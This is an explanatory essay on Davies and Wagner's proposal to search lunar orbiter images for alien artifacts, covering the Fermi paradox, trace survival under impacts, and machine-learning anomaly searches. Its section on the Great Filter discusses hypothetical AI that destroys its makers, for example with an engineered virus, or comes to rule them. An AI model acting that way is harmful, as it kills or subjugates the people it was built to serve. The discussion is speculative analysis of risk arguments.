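# Davies and Wagner's Search for Alien Artifacts on the Moon, and Whether It Can Test the Claim That No One Has Visited

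## The premise that no alien technology has reached us

In a paper published online in 2011 and in print in 2013, the physicist Paul Davies and his Arizona State University colleague Robert Wagner proposed searching photographs of the Moon for traces of alien technology. The photographs come from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which has circled the Moon since 2009. The proposal is part of the search for alien artifacts, which are objects or surface changes made by non-human technology, whether or not the technology still works. This is a small branch of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which has mostly involved listening for radio signals.

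A search for alien artifacts bears on the no-visitors premise, the claim that no alien technology has ever reached the Solar System. Many arguments about life elsewhere, including several about the dangers of artificial intelligence, start from this premise. Writers often treat it as an observed fact, though people have looked closely at only a small part of the places where a visitor might have left something.

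### From Fermi's question to Hart and Tipler

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the many chances for civilizations to arise in a large, old galaxy and the lack of any sign of one. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "But where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Three people at the table later recalled that he was doubting whether interstellar travel is feasible, not whether aliens exist. Their recollections appear in Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015), an article on a website about interstellar flight. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later made the inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist".

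In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) began with what he called Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He argued that if there were other civilizations in the Galaxy, some would have achieved space travel and settled it, including Earth. He then argued against four kinds of rival explanation.

Hart used a fuel calculation to answer the objection that interstellar travel might be impossible. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc², and fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 Fc². If a third of that energy goes into motion, the ship needs 2.14 times its own mass in fuel to reach cruising speed. Because it must also carry fuel for braking, it sets out at nearly ten times its empty mass. Hart considered this requirement modest.

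Aliens might never have come because they prefer contemplation, destroyed themselves, or keep Earth as a nature reserve. Hart argued that any such explanation has to hold for every civilization in the Galaxy at every stage of its history, because one exception would have been enough to settle the whole Galaxy.

A shortage of time could explain why no alien technology has reached us only if two spacefaring species arose within two million years of each other in a Galaxy about ten billion years old. Hart imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, with each colony later sending out its own. At a tenth of light speed, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly double that if the colonists paused between voyages for as long as a voyage takes.

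The remaining possibility was that visitors came and left. Hart conceded that a visit 50 million years ago would involve no odd coincidence of dates, but argued that it would not explain why nobody came later and stayed. He concluded that ours is probably the first civilization in the Galaxy.

Tipler's 1980 paper, "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", replaced the colonists with self-replicating probes, machines that travel to another star and build copies of themselves from local material. Tipler assumed that such a probe would have about human intelligence, and estimated that with the rockets of the day it could explore or colonize the Galaxy in under 300 million years. The initial outlay would be less than the cost of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years. Tipler (2007) restated the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*. In this version, the first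 probe takes 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, copies itself out of asteroids and sends the copies onward, and every star system has a probe within 100 million years. Because only one launch is needed, almost any motive for exploring would be enough.

### What an untouched Earth supports

At least three claims go under the name of Fact A, and they differ a good deal in strength:

- (a) No takeover: no alien technology has taken over the Solar System.
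- (b) No visit: no alien technology has ever come here. This is the no-visitors premise in its strict form.
- (c) Nothing known: nobody has identified any alien technology here.

Hart's wording is close to "no takeover", since he allowed in a parenthesis that visitors may have come and gone. Tipler's argument requires "no visit", because the probes he describes would go everywhere without necessarily settling. But he called undeniable only the fact that aliens are "not obviously present on our planet, or in our solar system", which amounts to "nothing known".

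The evidence for "no takeover" is very good. Freitas (1983), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, pointed out that a civilization set on using all available matter would have dismantled the planets and stripped the Sun of its fuel, and humans would not exist. But humans were therefore bound to find that no takeover had happened here, however common takeovers are elsewhere. The economist Robin Hanson builds on this selection effect. In his model, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, some civilizations spread at close to the speed of light and transform everything they reach. Observers like us are outside those regions, and would see one coming only shortly before it arrived. The claim of "no takeover" is hardly in doubt, but how much the selection effect weakens it as evidence about takeovers elsewhere depends on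 disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

An untouched Earth is much weaker evidence that nothing ever visited. Freitas supposed that a typical probe would be one to ten metres across. By his count, people had examined less than 50 million of the roughly 100 billion square kilometres of solid surface beyond Earth finely enough to detect one, which left 99.95 per cent unexamined. For objects in open space, the unexamined share was at least 99.999 per cent. Missing material would not reveal visitors either, because building a probe for every star in the Galaxy would use only about as much mass as the asteroid Ceres, and a visitor that made only one generation of ten copies would use up a single asteroid 400 metres wide. Freitas concluded that the Fermi paradox could not count against the existence of aliens until someone had searched, and in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985)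 he called the argument a sophism.

Spacecraft have mapped far more of the Solar System since 1983, especially the Moon. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, the engineer Alex Ellery (2022) defends Hart and Tipler but grants that nobody has mapped the Solar System well enough to rule out undetected probes. He then says that the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon at half-metre resolution and that no artifacts have turned up, citing Davies and Wagner. But their paper only proposed a search, and as of 2026 nobody has reported a systematic search of the orbiter's whole image archive. Ellery's remark therefore supports the claim that no artifacts are known on the Moon, but gives little support to the claim that no one has visited.

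A few recent claims would, if correct, overturn even the weaker premise that no alien technology is known to have reached us, though none has produced an object that anyone can examine. In two 2025 papers, Beatriz Villarroel, Stephen Bruehl and colleagues studied star-like flashes on Palomar Observatory photographic plates from before the first satellite launch in 1957. They reported that some flashes lie along lines and that flashes are more frequent around the dates of nuclear tests. They also reported fewer flashes than expected within Earth's shadow, as would happen if the flashes were sunlight reflecting off objects in orbit. Hambly and Blair had argued in 2024, from the shapes of similar spots, that flaws in the photographic emulsion are the more likely cause. Some researchers have also suggested that the interstellar object 'Oumuamua was a light sail, although Ellery notes that most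 accept it was a natural body. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, argues for taking alien visitors seriously as an explanation of UFO reports.

### The argument from missing alien AI

Hanson gave the Fermi paradox its best-known modern form in *The Great Filter* (1998). Dead matter seldom, if ever, becomes a civilization that spreads through space, so at least one step along the way must be very improbable. Hanson calls that step, or set of steps, the Great Filter. If it lies behind us, for instance at the origin of life, humanity has been lucky. If it lies ahead, something tends to stop civilizations at about our stage, and AI is an obvious candidate. Hanson starts from the fact that aliens "haven't substantially colonized Earth yet", so his argument requires only "no takeover".

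The case against that suspect runs as follows.

1. Many civilizations arose in the Galaxy before ours.
2. Most of them built advanced AI, and the AI commonly destroyed its makers.
3. An AI that had destroyed its makers would usually go on to spread to other stars.
4. The Galaxy is old enough for at least one such AI to have arrived here.
5. None has.
6. So AI is not the Great Filter, or AI of this destroying and expanding kind is rare.

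*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains the core of this reasoning and accepts that a hostile AI cannot be the filter in the normal sense because it is itself a civilization that might expand. Another LessWrong post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, uses the reasoning to reassure readers. It assumes that humanity is not special, so whatever AI does here it has already done in countless other places. An AI that seized its planet and kept growing would make stars brighten, dim or disappear, and any that arose in our group of galaxies would probably have consumed us by now. Since we observe none of this, the post argues, something must halt growth before that point. It concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the usual picture of AI catastrophe, but plenty of reason to worry about an unidentified filter.

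What step 5 must establish depends on what the AI would do on arrival. For the all-consuming AI in that post, it is enough that no takeover has happened and that we see no engineering among the stars. For an AI that sends small probes like Tipler's, step 5 has to mean that no probe has ever visited. *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, starts from a weaker claim, that we see no evidence of past or present visits. This is a fair statement of the puzzle, but it establishes step 5 only if visitors would have left traces that somebody would have noticed by now.

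Suppose, though, that step 5 is true. A commenter on the reassuring post objected that civilizations which survived their AI are missing as well. A little algebra shows how much damage this does. Let N be the number of earlier civilizations within reach of us, and d the share of them that AI destroys. Let x be the chance that an AI which has destroyed its makers then expands as far as the Sun, and y the same chance for a civilization that survives. If each civilization fares independently, the probability that nobody has arrived is

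(1 − [dx + (1 − d)y])^N.

When x and y are equal, d cancels and the expression becomes (1 − x)^N. With a thousand civilizations and a one per cent chance of expansion, the probability of an empty Solar System is about 1 in 23,000, whether AI destroys a tenth of civilizations or nine tenths. The absence of visitors is then strong evidence that expanding civilizations of every kind are rare, but it isn't evidence about how often AI destroys its makers. Anyone who finds that absence reassuring about AI has to assume that an AI that destroys its makers is more likely to expand than a civilization that keeps its AI under control. The commenter asked the post's author whether that was the claim and did not get a clear yes.

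The number N may also be tiny. If life or intelligence almost never arises, the probability of an empty Solar System is close to one whatever the values of d, x and y, and we can't learn anything about AI from the emptiness. Tipler leans this way, citing the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the probability of intelligence evolving on a planet with single-celled life is below 10 to the power of minus one million. The discussion under *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* includes a less extreme candidate, the origin of complex cells, which seems to have happened only once on Earth. According to *In order to greatly reduce xrisk design*, if the filter is early, too few civilizations reach our level for us to learn anything about our own fate from theirs.

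Step 3 can also be challenged. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI ends civilizations before they can establish themselves on more than one planet, leaving them detectable by radio for 100 to 200 years. Garrett uses this lifetime in the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a chain of fractions and by the lifetime L of a civilization that transmits. With optimistic fractions, the number of such civilizations in the Galaxy is about 0.01 L, or one to two. This estimate is consistent with the failure of radio searches so far, and it requires no assumption about visits beyond "no takeover".

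Garrett's explanation requires the AI to stay at home or perish. In one scenario Garrett describes, automated weapons start a nuclear war that destroys both the machines and their makers. In the other, a superintelligent AI removes its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, and survives. Garrett grants that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel, but gives no reason why this one would stay at home. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same difficulty, and Hart's old requirement also applies, because every surviving AI would have to stay at home. If Garrett is nonetheless right, the reassuring argument is reversed, and an empty Solar System becomes evidence that AI destroys civilizations. With x set to zero in the example above and y kept at one per cent, an empty Solar System is about 3,000 times likelier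 if AI destroys nine tenths of civilizations than if it destroys one tenth.

Some writers have tried to explain why an AI might not expand. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, also on LessWrong, takes the silence as evidence that AI ends up ruling its makers and forbidding open-ended expansion. The astronomer Sergei Popov suggested in 2026 that a rational AI would see little point in expansion if prestige or romance were the main motives for it. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, disagrees with Popov, arguing that expansion is sensible insurance and takes few resources. A 10-kilogram probe at one per cent of light speed carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and one launch a year for 10,000 years would cover every star system within 100 light-years. Ivliev expects such expansion to be quiet, with small machines and modest use of resources,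 and infers from the lack of any such artifact that no old civilization within reach got that far. This version depends more than any other on the premise that no one has visited, because the quieter the expansion, the less we can infer from its absence from our records.

Vinding accepts quiet expansion and draws the opposite conclusion. *Silent cosmic rulers* (2024) describes a scenario in which aliens have spread widely without remaking what they reach, so that "no takeover" and "nothing known" are both true and "no visit" is false. In *From AI to distant probes* (2024), Vinding imagines that AI-driven probes from Earth one day observe life on other planets. If the first civilization to explore goes on to observe a thousand others at about our stage, then only one in 1,001 civilizations at that stage is the explorer. Vinding argues that anyone who thinks our descendants might send such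 probes should therefore think it even more likely that someone is already observing us. The arithmetic holds within the scenario, but the argument assumes that we are a random member of the group and leaves out the possibility that nobody ever sends probes or finds anyone to observe.

Any account in which visitors stay quiet must also explain why they would. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post about a related proposal in which civilizations spread and then lie dormant, raises this question, since even dormant civilizations should have machines gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting away. Hart's demand for no exceptions is easier to meet here than it was for Garrett, because a first arrival that controlled the whole region could enforce its own habits on latecomers. An untouched Earth cannot settle the question, and no search could find visitors that hid every trace. Freitas therefore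 confined his analysis to visitors that had not hidden their technology perfectly, and a search of the Moon must be limited in the same way.

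## What Davies and Wagner proposed, and how long traces would last

In *Searching for alien artifacts on the moon*, Davies and Wagner (2013) discuss how SETI could widen its search on a small budget. They call the likelihood of finding any trace of alien activity on the Moon "exceedingly low", but they recommend looking because photographs of the Moon already exist and a find would be among the greatest discoveries in science. They never mention the Fermi paradox or discuss what it would mean to find nothing.

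### Choosing a search by its cost

Davies and Wagner expect any alien intelligence to be very old, perhaps many millions of years old, and almost certainly post-biological, meaning that designed systems have taken over from the living creatures that first built them. Humans may be unable to predict anything specific about such an intelligence, so searchers should look for any sign of artificiality, deliberate or accidental, in every large body of data they can get, and should choose among databases more by cost than by plausibility. The paper also gives genomes as an example, since laboratories already sequence DNA and a simple program could check it for a planted message at almost no expense.

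A search is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost. Davies and Wagner in effect treat the chance as unknowable and the value as enormous, so they compare searches only by cost. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but a cheap search may not be informative. On the Moon, choosing by cost means searching the open surface, which a spacecraft is photographing anyway, rather than underground caves, where they say objects would last much longer.

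The idea of looking on the Moon is older than Davies and Wagner's paper. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Arthur C. Clarke's 1951 idea of a lunar beacon and Carl Sagan's 1963 suggestion that orbital surveys might reveal alien bases. Davies and Wagner cite Freitas's 1983 call to search for artifacts. In the 1990s Alexey Arkhipov added that debris and waste might be more widespread than anything aliens had installed on purpose.

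### Four kinds of trace

Davies and Wagner set aside their own warning about prediction and assume, "for the sake of argument", that aliens have roughly human reasoning and motives. This assumption fits poorly with a post-biological intelligence, but without something like it they could not say what a searcher should look for. They list four classes of traces: messages, scientific instruments, trash, and engineering of the surface.

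The form of a message would depend on when the visitors came. Visitors in the last few thousand years would have seen a technological society developing on Earth, and might have left a capsule near a landmark such as the large, fresh crater Tycho, with a radio beacon or a splash of paint. The orbiter's Narrow Angle Camera (NAC) could probably show it. Visitors a few million years ago might have done the same, but only if seeing big-brained, tool-making animals had led them to expect somebody to come looking. A message meant to last hundreds of millions of years would have to be buried deep, since a destructive meteorite would probably hit any given spot in that time. It would not show up in photographs, and it would need a beacon whose signal could get through several metres of regolith, the Moon's loose layer of dust and broken rock. Davies and Wagner suggest a few places that visitors might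 have considered special, including the poles, the point directly below Earth and the point opposite it on the far side. Even there, a search would require ground-penetrating radar or digging.

Scientific instruments would be harder to find than a recent message, because nobody would have had a reason to make them conspicuous. Even a large radio telescope on the far side might be only a few tens of metres across. Davies and Wagner suggest looking for the power source instead. Solar panels would appear as large, black geometric shapes, and the obvious place for them is near the poles, where some ground gets almost constant sunlight. Permanently dark craters nearby would suit an infrared telescope. NAC has covered the poles very well, and Davies and Wagner report "no obvious solar arrays". This is the paper's only search result, and they don't say who looked or how many images were examined.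 The result also applies only to panels that have been kept clean. A dead instrument, or one with a nuclear power source, could still be there.

Visitors would probably leave trash because lifting material off the Moon takes a lot of energy. The Apollo crews left most of their equipment behind. Davies and Wagner consider a search for dropped tools hopeless, but think habitat domes or solar arrays might remain visible after millions of years.

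They are more interested in spent nuclear fuel, since some of it would stay radioactive for a very long time. They argue that any deposit of plutonium would have to be artificial, because whatever plutonium the Moon started with decayed long ago. Plutonium's longest-lived isotope, plutonium-244, has a half-life of about 81 million years, so less than one part in 10^16 of the original stock survives. This argument now needs qualifying, because researchers have found plutonium-244 from exploding or colliding stars in deep-sea deposits on Earth, and Costello, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Gardening on the Moon*, predict how it should be distributed in lunar soil. Only a concentrated lump, not a few scattered atoms, would therefore show that the plutonium was artificial. The plutonium that reactors burn is mostly a different isotope, plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years,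 so less than a trillionth of it would be left after a million years. Davies and Wagner doubt that the orbiter could help, because a waste dump would be small and inconspicuous. They leave this search to a future mission with a suitable gamma-ray detector.

They also recommend looking for trash in lava tubes, the tunnels that flowing lava left under the lunar plains. The orbiter had found three openings, each about 100 metres across, that might lead into such tunnels. Visitors might have sheltered there from radiation and meteorites, the same protection that makes the tubes attractive for a human base. Anything the visitors left would last almost indefinitely. Cameras in orbit cannot see inside the tunnels, so this search would require a robot or a crew on the ground.

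The last class covers mines, quarries and construction. Old workings are difficult to tell from natural features, since a round open-cast mine might look like an impact crater after millions of years. A rectangular or spiral excavation would be easier to recognize. NAC could show large works of this kind, but someone would still have to analyse the shape of the ground to establish whether a doubtful pit was artificial.

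### The labour of looking

When Davies and Wagner wrote, NAC had imaged over 25 per cent of the Moon at resolutions down to 50 centimetres per pixel. The images already showed alien-looking objects made by humans, including those at the Apollo sites and the uncrewed American and Soviet landers. The astronauts had left thin, dark trails of disturbed dust, and two Soviet rovers had left tracks kilometres long. Most of the other craft showed up only as an odd-looking shadow, sometimes with a faint halo where the landing rockets had blown away dust.

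Shadows make small objects easier to notice. EarthSky's *Look for alien artifacts on moon, says renowned scientist* reproduces an image of the lander Surveyor 6 casting an 18-metre shadow with the Sun 8 degrees above the horizon. At that angle a shadow is about seven times the object's height, so the lander is roughly 2.5 metres tall. A one-metre probe, at the lower end of the sizes Freitas considered, would be only two pixels wide but would cast a shadow about 14 pixels long. But boulders also cast long shadows, and the people who found the human spacecraft knew roughly where to look.

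A search for alien objects has no such starting point. Each NAC frame contains 500 million pixels, and an object ten metres square would fill about 400 of them. Davies and Wagner estimate that a person needs 30 to 60 minutes to inspect a frame closely enough to find something like a Surveyor lander. Inspecting the more than 340,000 images then public would have taken 170,000 to 340,000 hours. They expected close to 1,000,000 images by the time the camera had covered the whole Moon. Those would take 500,000 to 1,000,000 hours to inspect, or 250 to 500 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Twenty thousand volunteers could finish in 25 to 50 hours each if only one of them looked at each image.

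The archive has since grown larger than that forecast. Centauri Dreams' *Is ET Lurking in Our Cosmic Backyard?* (2021) says that about two million sites had been photographed at sub-metre resolution, and that no one had inspected the vast majority of the photographs. If each site corresponds to one frame, the labour doubles. The search is cheap only in money, because NASA has paid for the photographs and volunteers would work for free.

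Software was the obvious alternative. Wagner, then an undergraduate working for the camera team, had written a program that searched about 200 images an hour for simple pits. At that speed, one copy could search a million images in about seven months of continuous running. The program picked out the features most likely to be pits, and a person then decided what they were. With its help, one person could search thousands of images a day.

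Davies and Wagner nevertheless preferred volunteers in the near term, because a program of that period could find only what its programmers had specified. Straight edges and sharp angles are easier to specify than a smooth surface half covered in soil or the worn edge of a quarry. Writing the program would have meant guessing what aliens build, which the rule about cheap data was meant to avoid. A person can notice something odd without having defined it beforehand. The model was Galaxy Zoo, in which members of the public classified galaxies, and a lunar counterpart called Moon Zoo was already running. Davies and Wagner expected volunteers to disagree, skip images and overlook things, and predicted that Moon Zoo would produce some claims of alien artifacts. Their objection to software is weaker today because later researchers have trained programs to flag whatever differs from ordinary ground.

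### How long an object would stay visible

The Moon has no weather or moving plates, so impacts cause nearly all the erosion there. Davies and Wagner consider these impacts rare. They cite Apollo 12's seismometer, which detected about one grapefruit-sized impactor a month within 350 kilometres. At that rate, an object measuring 10 metres by 10 metres would take a direct hit about once in 320 million years. They also cite calculations that an object a few tens of metres across could take hundreds of millions of years to disappear into the regolith. They add that gardening, the slow churning of the soil by impacts, brings buried objects back up.

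Davies and Wagner also write that dust would probably coat an instrument within a few hundred years and make it hard to tell from a natural feature. A large object can still stand above the soil long after it has come to look like a rock. Traces of a visit two billion years ago might be exceedingly difficult to identify, and traces from 100 million years ago somewhat easier. The best hope is a visit within the last few million years, but Davies and Wagner see no reason to think that a visit would have been recent. If a single visit was equally likely at any time in the Solar System's 4.5 billion years, the chance that it happened in the last five million years is about one in 900.

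Five years after the paper appeared online, *Quantifying crater production and regolith overturn on the Moon with temporal imaging* (Speyerer and colleagues, 2016) used before-and-after pictures from the same camera to show that the surface changes faster than scientists had thought. According to *Dynamic Moon!*, the LROC camera team's account of the work, 14,000 pairs of NAC images revealed over 200 new craters, up to 43 metres wide, and more than 47,000 "splotches". These are small changes in brightness without a visible rim, and most were probably made by debris from a larger impact nearby. The team estimated from their sizes and frequency that splotches churn the top few centimetres of 99 per cent of the surface in about 81,000 years.

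That is more than 100 times faster than in earlier models, which counted only tiny meteorites and left out the debris. A single impact can disturb the surface far from its crater. In *New crater on the Moon and a swarm of secondaries*, Robinson, Boyd and colleagues, including Wagner, found that the impact that formed a crater only 18.8 metres across in March 2013 had produced splotches up to 30 kilometres away.

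The churning is fast but shallow. Costello (2020), in *Impact Impacts on the Moon, Mercury, and Europa*, rebuilt an Apollo-era model to include the debris, then checked it against drill cores and the splotch counts. In the new model, impacts turn over the top two or three centimetres at least 100 times in 80,000 years, but can be relied on to turn over the top metre only once in a billion years. Costello also quotes a formula that an earlier researcher fitted to the Apollo cores, in which soil that has been at the surface reaches a depth of

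4.39 × 10⁻⁵ × t^0.45 metres

after t years. This gives about 2 centimetres after a million years, 17 after 100 million and 50 after a billion.

The 2026 model by Costello and colleagues gives less reason to expect buried things to resurface. In the upper metres, falling debris buries and compacts soil more than it digs it up, so surface material tends to move downward. Dust that has been settling on the Moon for 10 million years should reach a depth of about 10 centimetres, and dust that has been settling for 80 million years should reach about a metre. Similarly, in a computer model of the lunar plains described in *Physical and Chemical Evolution of Lunar Mare Regolith*, material typically spends only a few million years at the surface.

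These results describe loose soil, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen to a rigid object. How long a trace lasts depends mostly on its size. Footprints and rover tracks will be gone in a few tens of thousands of years, not the few million scientists once expected. A flat panel or a dropped tool could disappear within some millions of years, and a machine a metre tall might stay above ground for tens of millions. The new measurements don't contradict the estimate that burying something tens of metres high would take hundreds of millions of years. When NASA announced the 2016 result, it also warned that equipment on the surface would have to withstand small particles moving at up to 500 metres per second. Such impacts might break up an abandoned machine long before the soil covered it.

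Davies and Wagner's estimate that dust would coat an object in a few hundred years is harder to check, and they give no source for it. At the measured rate, splotches scattered at random would churn only about 2 per cent of the ground in 300 years. The coating must therefore be a much thinner film than the layer that Speyerer and colleagues studied. Such a film would hide a panel's colour but not the shape or shadow of a tall object.

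For a visit a few million years ago, which Davies and Wagner call the best hope, the loss of surface markings matters more than burial. Trails, tracks and halos of blown dust helped people recognize human spacecraft in the images, but after a million years they would all be gone, so a searcher would have to pick out the object from an enormous number of rocks by its shape and shadow alone.

### Factories on the Moon

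Tipler's argument depends on self-replicating probes, which might have left a different kind of evidence. Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that such probes would have done their manufacturing on the Moon. Asteroids contain useful metals, but these are spread over many bodies in different orbits, and asteroid gravity is too weak to make materials easy to handle. The Moon has aluminium and silicon in its highlands, iron and titanium in its plains, and enough gravity to keep materials in place.

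Ellery works out the scale from designs for human industry on the Moon. A ten-tonne factory makes two copies of itself every six months, so the number of factories triples with each generation and reaches about 1.5 million after 13 generations, or six and a half years. Each needs two megawatts, and together they need three terawatts, about as much electricity as the whole Earth uses. Because the lunar night lasts two weeks, Ellery expects the probes to use nuclear reactors rather than solar panels. The reactors would probably run on thorium, which is plentiful on parts of the near side and turns into fissile uranium-233 when it absorbs neutrons. The factories would consume nearly 4,000 tonnes of it a year.

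Little of this would show up in a photograph millions of years later. Ellery expects a self-replicating machine to avoid waste by recycling its chemicals and reusing its old parts, so it would leave no slag heaps or scrapyards. The reactors could be underground. Impacts would destroy and bury whatever remained on the surface in about 40 to 80 million years on average, or up to 300 million for some materials. Mining is a partial exception. To produce 90 million tonnes a year, the factories would have to dig at least a metre deep over some 50 square kilometres annually, and fresh workings of that size would almost certainly show in NAC images.

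The reactors would also leave by-products, including neodymium-144 and barium-137. Ellery proposes looking for places where the ratio of thorium to each of these is abnormal. A similar anomaly, an unusual shortage of uranium-235 at Oklo in Gabon, revealed that a natural reactor had run there about two billion years ago. On the Moon, the method would require very sensitive measurements on the ground, since neither isotope gives off radiation that an orbiting detector could pick up.

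Ellery expects the signature to be widespread, but that depends on what the probes did with their waste. Both isotopes also occur naturally. By Ellery's figures, the thorium-rich deposits contain about 180 parts per million of neodymium, or some 300 tonnes in the top metre of each square kilometre. A year's fuel could yield at most 4,000 tonnes of fission products, and only a few per cent of that would be neodymium-144. That neodymium would be unmistakable if it were dumped in one place, but very hard to detect if it were spread over thousands of square kilometres.

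Ellery also suggests that probes might have buried an artifact to compensate any later civilization for the resources they had used. The most likely place would be among metal-rich asteroid remains deep in the lunar crust, where only a species already mining the Moon would come across it.

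## What the image searches have done

Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) reviewed proposed technosignatures (observable signs of technology) in *The Search for Technosignatures*. They wrote in May that a systematic search of the orbiter's images "remains to be done", and nobody has reported one since. In August, the group closest to attempting one still described a global map as a goal. So far, researchers have tested search methods on sites whose contents they already knew and have looked for one lost Soviet lander.

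### Moon Zoo

The volunteer search that Davies and Wagner preferred has not happened. Moon Zoo, the project they had in mind, asked members of the public to measure craters and mark other features of interest in pieces of NAC images, mainly to study lunar geology. In 2016 Roberto Bugiolacchi and colleagues compared the volunteers' craters around the Apollo 17 site with an expert's survey. The two agreed fairly well once the researchers had removed bad entries and merged different volunteers' marks on the same crater. Moon Zoo has since closed, and Vidal and colleagues mention the work only as a model for a possible future artifact search.

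Volunteers counted craters well, but that is weak evidence that they would notice an artifact. They knew what craters look like and saw them constantly, while an artifact would be something they had never seen and might appear in only one picture out of millions.

### Scoring the ground for oddness

*Automated Discovery of Anomalous Features in Ultra-Large Planetary Remote Sensing Datasets* (2024), by Lesnikowski, Bickel and Angerhausen, describes a model that learns what ordinary ground looks like, which largely answers Davies and Wagner's objection to software. The researchers also had a practical use in mind, finding crashed spacecraft. People searching by eye had taken about two months to find the crash site of India's Chandrayaan-2 lander after it fell silent in September 2019, and an Indian probe that hit the Moon in 2008 was still missing.

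The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a picture and the other rebuilds an approximation of it.

1. The researchers took about 1,000 NAC images at random from across the Moon and cut them into squares of 64 by 64 pixels. This gave 52 million patches, each between 32 and 128 metres wide. Nobody checked that they showed ordinary ground, but nearly all of them did, because most of the Moon is ordinary.
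2. The first network, the encoder, reduces the 4,096 brightness values in a patch to a code of 256 numbers. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the patch from the code.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the copies as close to the originals as possible. Because 256 numbers cannot record every pixel, the networks do best on patterns that recur in millions of patches. Training also pulls the codes of typical patches towards zero.
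4. The trained model then rebuilds a patch it has never seen. A poor copy, or a code far from zero, means that the patch is unusual.

The model combines these two signs in an anomaly score,

a(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖μ‖².

Here x is the patch, x̂ is the rebuilt copy, and μ is the code. The first term adds up the squared differences in brightness at each pixel. The second measures how far the code is from zero, and λ sets the weight of that term. A pit with a sharp black edge scores higher than smooth soil. The researchers set no cut-off above which a patch counts as anomalous, so the result is a ranking.

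They chose λ using images of the Apollo 15 site, then tested the model on hand-labelled images of other places. They measured success by average precision. To calculate it, one goes down the ranking from the oddest patch, notes at each correct patch the share of patches so far that were correct, and averages those shares. The last column below uses this average to estimate roughly how many patches a person would have to inspect for each correct one.

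| Feature | Average precision | Gain over chance | Patches per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh craters | 0.00754 | 327 times | 130 |
| Volcanic pits | 0.00399 | 239 times | 250 |
| Irregular mare patches (odd volcanic features) | 0.000201 | 13 times | 5,000 |
| Apollo 16 lander | 0.000106 | 6.8 times | 9,400 |
| Rockfalls | 0.000057 | 2.5 times | 17,500 |
| Apollo 12 lander | 0.0000525 | 3.3 times | 19,000 |
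| Surveyor 3 probe | 0.0000346 | 2.2 times | 29,000 |

Surveyor 3, an American lander about three metres across, appears in 39 of some 2.5 million image patches, or about one in 64,000. Among the patches the model flags, it appears in about one in 29,000, and nearly all the others show rock, mostly craters and boulders.

Lesnikowski and colleagues point out that these figures understate how well the model finds unusual things, because a boulder field counts as a mistake in a test for pits even though it is a real anomaly. This defence is fair for geologists using the model, but a boulder field is still a false alarm for someone looking for artifacts.

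The poor result for Surveyor 3 is partly due to its size. At half a metre per pixel, the probe is six pixels wide and fills less than one per cent of a patch, so a scatter of bright boulders can easily add more to the score. The researchers expect smaller patches to work better for small objects. They also excluded test images taken when the Sun was very low, which are noisy and full of shadow. That is reasonable for judging the model, but a search for artifacts might need those images because of their long shadows.

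Computing time would not prevent a search of the entire archive. The researchers estimate that one ordinary graphics card could score it in about 173 days, and a hundred rented ones in about two. They calculate that the model works 6,400 times faster than a person, but this assumes a person spends one second on every patch, or 17.8 hours on an image. Davies and Wagner allowed 30 to 60 minutes for a frame about twice as large. At that pace, the model would be only 90 to 180 times faster. Neither comparison includes the time people would need to check what the model flagged.

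### Why some published figures look much better

Sander and Wöhler (2025), in *Lunar Technosignatures*, trained three newer kinds of model on a single NAC image of the Apollo 15 site with the area around the lander cut out, then tested them on that area. They report an average precision of 0.90 for the lander, thousands of times higher than any spacecraft result in the table. For Apollo 17, the best result with the same method was 0.62.

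The difference comes largely from how they set up the test. They used about 5,500 overlapping patches at each site, all close to the lander. Their published scores imply that roughly one Apollo 15 patch in six contained the lander, compared with one in 64,000 for Surveyor 3. Chance would therefore have given an average precision of about 0.16 for Apollo 15. An early version of the autoencoder shows the same effect. According to Sander and Wöhler, it reached 0.49 at the Apollo 17 site in 2020, when its makers used about a thousandth as much data.

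The false-alarm rate is a better guide to how a method would perform on the whole Moon. Judging by its published scores, Sander and Wöhler's best model for Apollo 15 wrongly flagged about 1.5 per cent of the patches without a lander. If that rate held everywhere, two million images cut into patches of the same size would produce more than 150 million false alarms. The true rate could be higher, since the model was trained to recognise normal ground using the same image it was tested on.

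### Thirteen human objects and two false alarms

Kelahan, Angerhausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Based Search for Lunar Anomalies*, name Davies and Wagner's proposal as one of their inspirations. They include all three of the autoencoder's designers, and they tested the same model on images of 13 human landing and crash sites: the six Apollo landers, Surveyor 3, the Soviet Luna 24, three Chinese landers, and the impact sites of an Apollo 13 rocket stage and the European probe SMART-1. The model's average precision was about three times better than chance.

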